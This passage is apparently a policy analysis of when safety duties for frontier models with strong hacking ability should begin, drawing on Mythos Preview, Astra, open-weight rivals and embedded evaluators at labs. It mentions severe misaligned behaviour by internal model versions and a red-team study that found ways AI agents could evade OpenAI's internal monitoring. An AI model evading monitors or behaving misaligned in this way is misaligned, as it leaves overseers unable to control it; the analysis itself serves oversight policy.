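|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before internal use | By 24 February | 0 |
| First internal use | 24 February | 0 |
| Restricted release | 7 April | 42 |
| General release | 9 June | 105 |

The last row understates the lag of a release trigger. Its 105 days end on 9 June, when Fable 5, a model of similar strength to Mythos Preview, went on general release. Fable 5 was a configuration of a new model, according to Anthropic (2026). Mythos Preview itself does not seem to have reached the general public at all, so a general-release trigger applied to that model alone would never have taken effect.

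The true starting date could be earlier or later than 24 February. Mythos Preview may already have been able to hack well during training, which would make every delay longer. Or the early version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, which would make the delays shorter. The alignment review tested for unwanted behaviour, so it doesn't show when the model first passed any hacking threshold.

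Mythos Preview also kept changing after its restricted release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the UK institute's first test, reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete the institute's other simulated attack. A rule requiring only one test, at release, would not have covered the newer version.

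OpenAI's Astra is a second, less complete example. OpenAI released it 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, but had been working on it for some time before the announcement. Two cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, and both models had releases planned. A release trigger would never apply to a model that a lab never intends to release, like the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

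### When an exemption would have ended

If a control on Mythos Preview had begun with its restricted release on 7 April and ended once a comparable model was available, the end date would depend almost entirely on what counts as comparable.

| What the exemption accepts as a substitute | Model | End of the control | Days it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model on sale with a similar jump in hacking ability | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 |
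| Open weights that have completed "The Last Ones" at least once | Kimi K3 | 27 July | 111 |
| Open weights that match Fable 5 at finding flaws | GLM-5.3 | 25 August | 140 |
| Open weights that match Fable 5.1 on a general ranking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 |
| Open weights that match Mythos Preview across hacking tests | None shown publicly | Still in force on 5 December | 242 so far |

The 16-day control would have been far too short. UK AISI counts both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, but GPT-5.5 was a closed product, so OpenAI could refuse requests and ban users. An exemption that accepted GPT-5.5 would have treated a model with these safeguards as a substitute for one without them.

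The evidence for Kimi K3 is a single success in 10 attempts. Mythos Preview first succeeded in 3 of 10, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time will manage one success or none in about 15% of such tests, so the success counts alone don't show that the two models differ. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and Mythos Preview reached step 22, which suggests a real difference. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control of the target program on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models of July 2026 did so on an average of 20.

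GLM-5.3 probably comes closest to being a real substitute among the models with detailed public results. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the company published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. In October, Epoch AI placed the model six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking benchmarks. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview, while counting back from the October date gives mid-March to mid-April, which just includes Mythos Preview.

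The wait may be longer than usual because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the trend, one would match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after its release, in May or June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gain in October suggests that a match could come much sooner. UK AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

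GLM-5.3 was already dangerous without matching Mythos Preview. When developers fix a flaw in Firefox, the repaired code becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and it did this for six Firefox releases. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A rule based only on whether open models have caught up with the best closed one would miss this danger, because the harm depends on how strong the defences are, not on which model is ahead.

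Officials had 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the publication of its weights, which was a typical gap. It was 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 11 days for GLM-5.3.

### Which dangers come before release

How much these delays matter depends on the danger, since most of the dangers below can arise before a model has any customers.

| Danger | Earliest stage | Does an equal model on the market reduce the added risk? |
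|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Training, once a saved copy is useful | Yes, if the thief could download the equal model |
| Misuse by staff | First staff access | Partly, if the equal model has no stronger safeguards |
| Misaligned behaviour | First training or test with tools | No |
| Automated AI research | Internal use | Very little |
| Misuse by many people | General release or open weights | Yes, if it is as easy to get and use |

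If security rules had taken effect only at restricted release, Mythos Preview would have had no required protection against theft for 42 days. During that time, a stolen copy would have had its greatest lead over other models the thief could get.

Misuse by staff is less likely than misuse by customers because there are so few staff. Suppose one person in a million would use a strong model for a serious attack. A lab with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, while a service with 300 million users would have about 300 such users. Employees may have versions with fewer safeguards, though, and they know how the monitoring works. Access limits and logs for staff seem proportionate before release, while the heavy filters a public product needs could wait until then.

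Misaligned behaviour is the clearest reason to act early. IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier, internal versions, and that Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved". A check at release would therefore have tested the best-behaved version, after the worst incidents had happened. An evaluation before internal use would not have been enough either, because the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring, and long tasks with network access were hard to test in advance.

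A duty that starts with an evaluation has to continue during internal use, because the model then gets new tools and longer tasks. A new version could need another test, and staff could have to restrict the model after an incident until they understand the cause.

A rival's product matters very little for automated research, because it doesn't slow a lab that has doubled its research speed with an internal model.

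Safeguards against mass misuse can reasonably wait until release, because they are meant to stop misuse by customers. The tests that show which safeguards a model needs have to come earlier, or the lab would have to build the safeguards after the public already had access.

### What a trigger inside the lab would cost

Computing is probably a small part of the cost of testing internal models' hacking ability. One attempt at the hacking test "The Last Ones" cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, so making 10 attempts every week would cost about $44,000 a year. A newer model might cost several times as much to run, but that would still be trivial for a large lab. Skilled testers' salaries would probably cost more.

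The effect of delay is harder to estimate. If a lab put one major new version into internal use each month and held each for a 24-hour review, it would lose 12 days of early use a year. A review long enough to catch the behaviour that Mythos Preview's review missed might take weeks. A lab could lose less early use by giving a few closely monitored staff access first and expanding access as evidence accumulated.

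The bigger problem is that outsiders can't see when the duty begins. They would need to know that a model exists, when staff started using it, how well it did on the tests and how much autonomy it has. Anthropic updated its safety policy on 24 February, the day staff first got access to Mythos Preview. The company decides whether an internal model is risky enough to need a Risk Report, and nobody outside could check that judgement for Mythos Preview because Anthropic did not announce the model for another six weeks.

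### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders enough access to check such facts. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

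OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

An evaluator with this kind of access could support a lab-frontier trigger in four steps:

1. Check the lab's records for new models and the date when staff first used each one.
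2. Run the agreed tests, or watch the lab's staff run them and inspect the raw results.
3. Compare the results with the threshold and check that the required safeguards are working.
4. Tell a regulator whether the duty has begun, without revealing how the lab built the model.

With Mythos Preview, this could have given officials up to 42 days' more notice than waiting for the restricted release. The fourth step would need a law or a new agreement, because the current arrangements are voluntary and focus on published reports. The regulator would need only a reliable answer about whether the model had crossed the threshold, not its design or exact scores.

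Some evidence suggests that close access turns up facts a company's own account might omit. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, two researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. A regulator relying on a general description of the monitoring system could easily have missed that gap.

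Ordinary outside testing reveals less. METR also tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic described the findings as consistent with its own assessment. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in hacking tests. METR's tests provided a second opinion on those two models, but they wouldn't reveal any model that Anthropic had not mentioned.

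Embedded evaluators can miss a model too, especially if their agreed scope excludes the team building it. Six people can't read every log at a company that runs hundreds of millions of AI sessions, so they need automatic alerts and the right to choose what to inspect. Their tests may also understate what a model can do. UK AISI thinks its methods slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

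The companies' control over publication matters less if a regulator receives the full findings. But it seriously limits what everyone else can learn, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. A request for delay could also remove much of the advantage of early access. If OpenAI had asked for a four-week delay in publishing a 7 August finding about Astra, the report would have come out a day after the model's release.

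Because METR is present at both companies, it could notice that they have the same dangerous ability before either releases it, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses. Neither company could do this alone, because they have commercial reasons not to tell each other. But METR could use what it learned at one company to judge the other only if both agreements allowed it, and it would still know nothing about unreleased models at labs that had not let it in.
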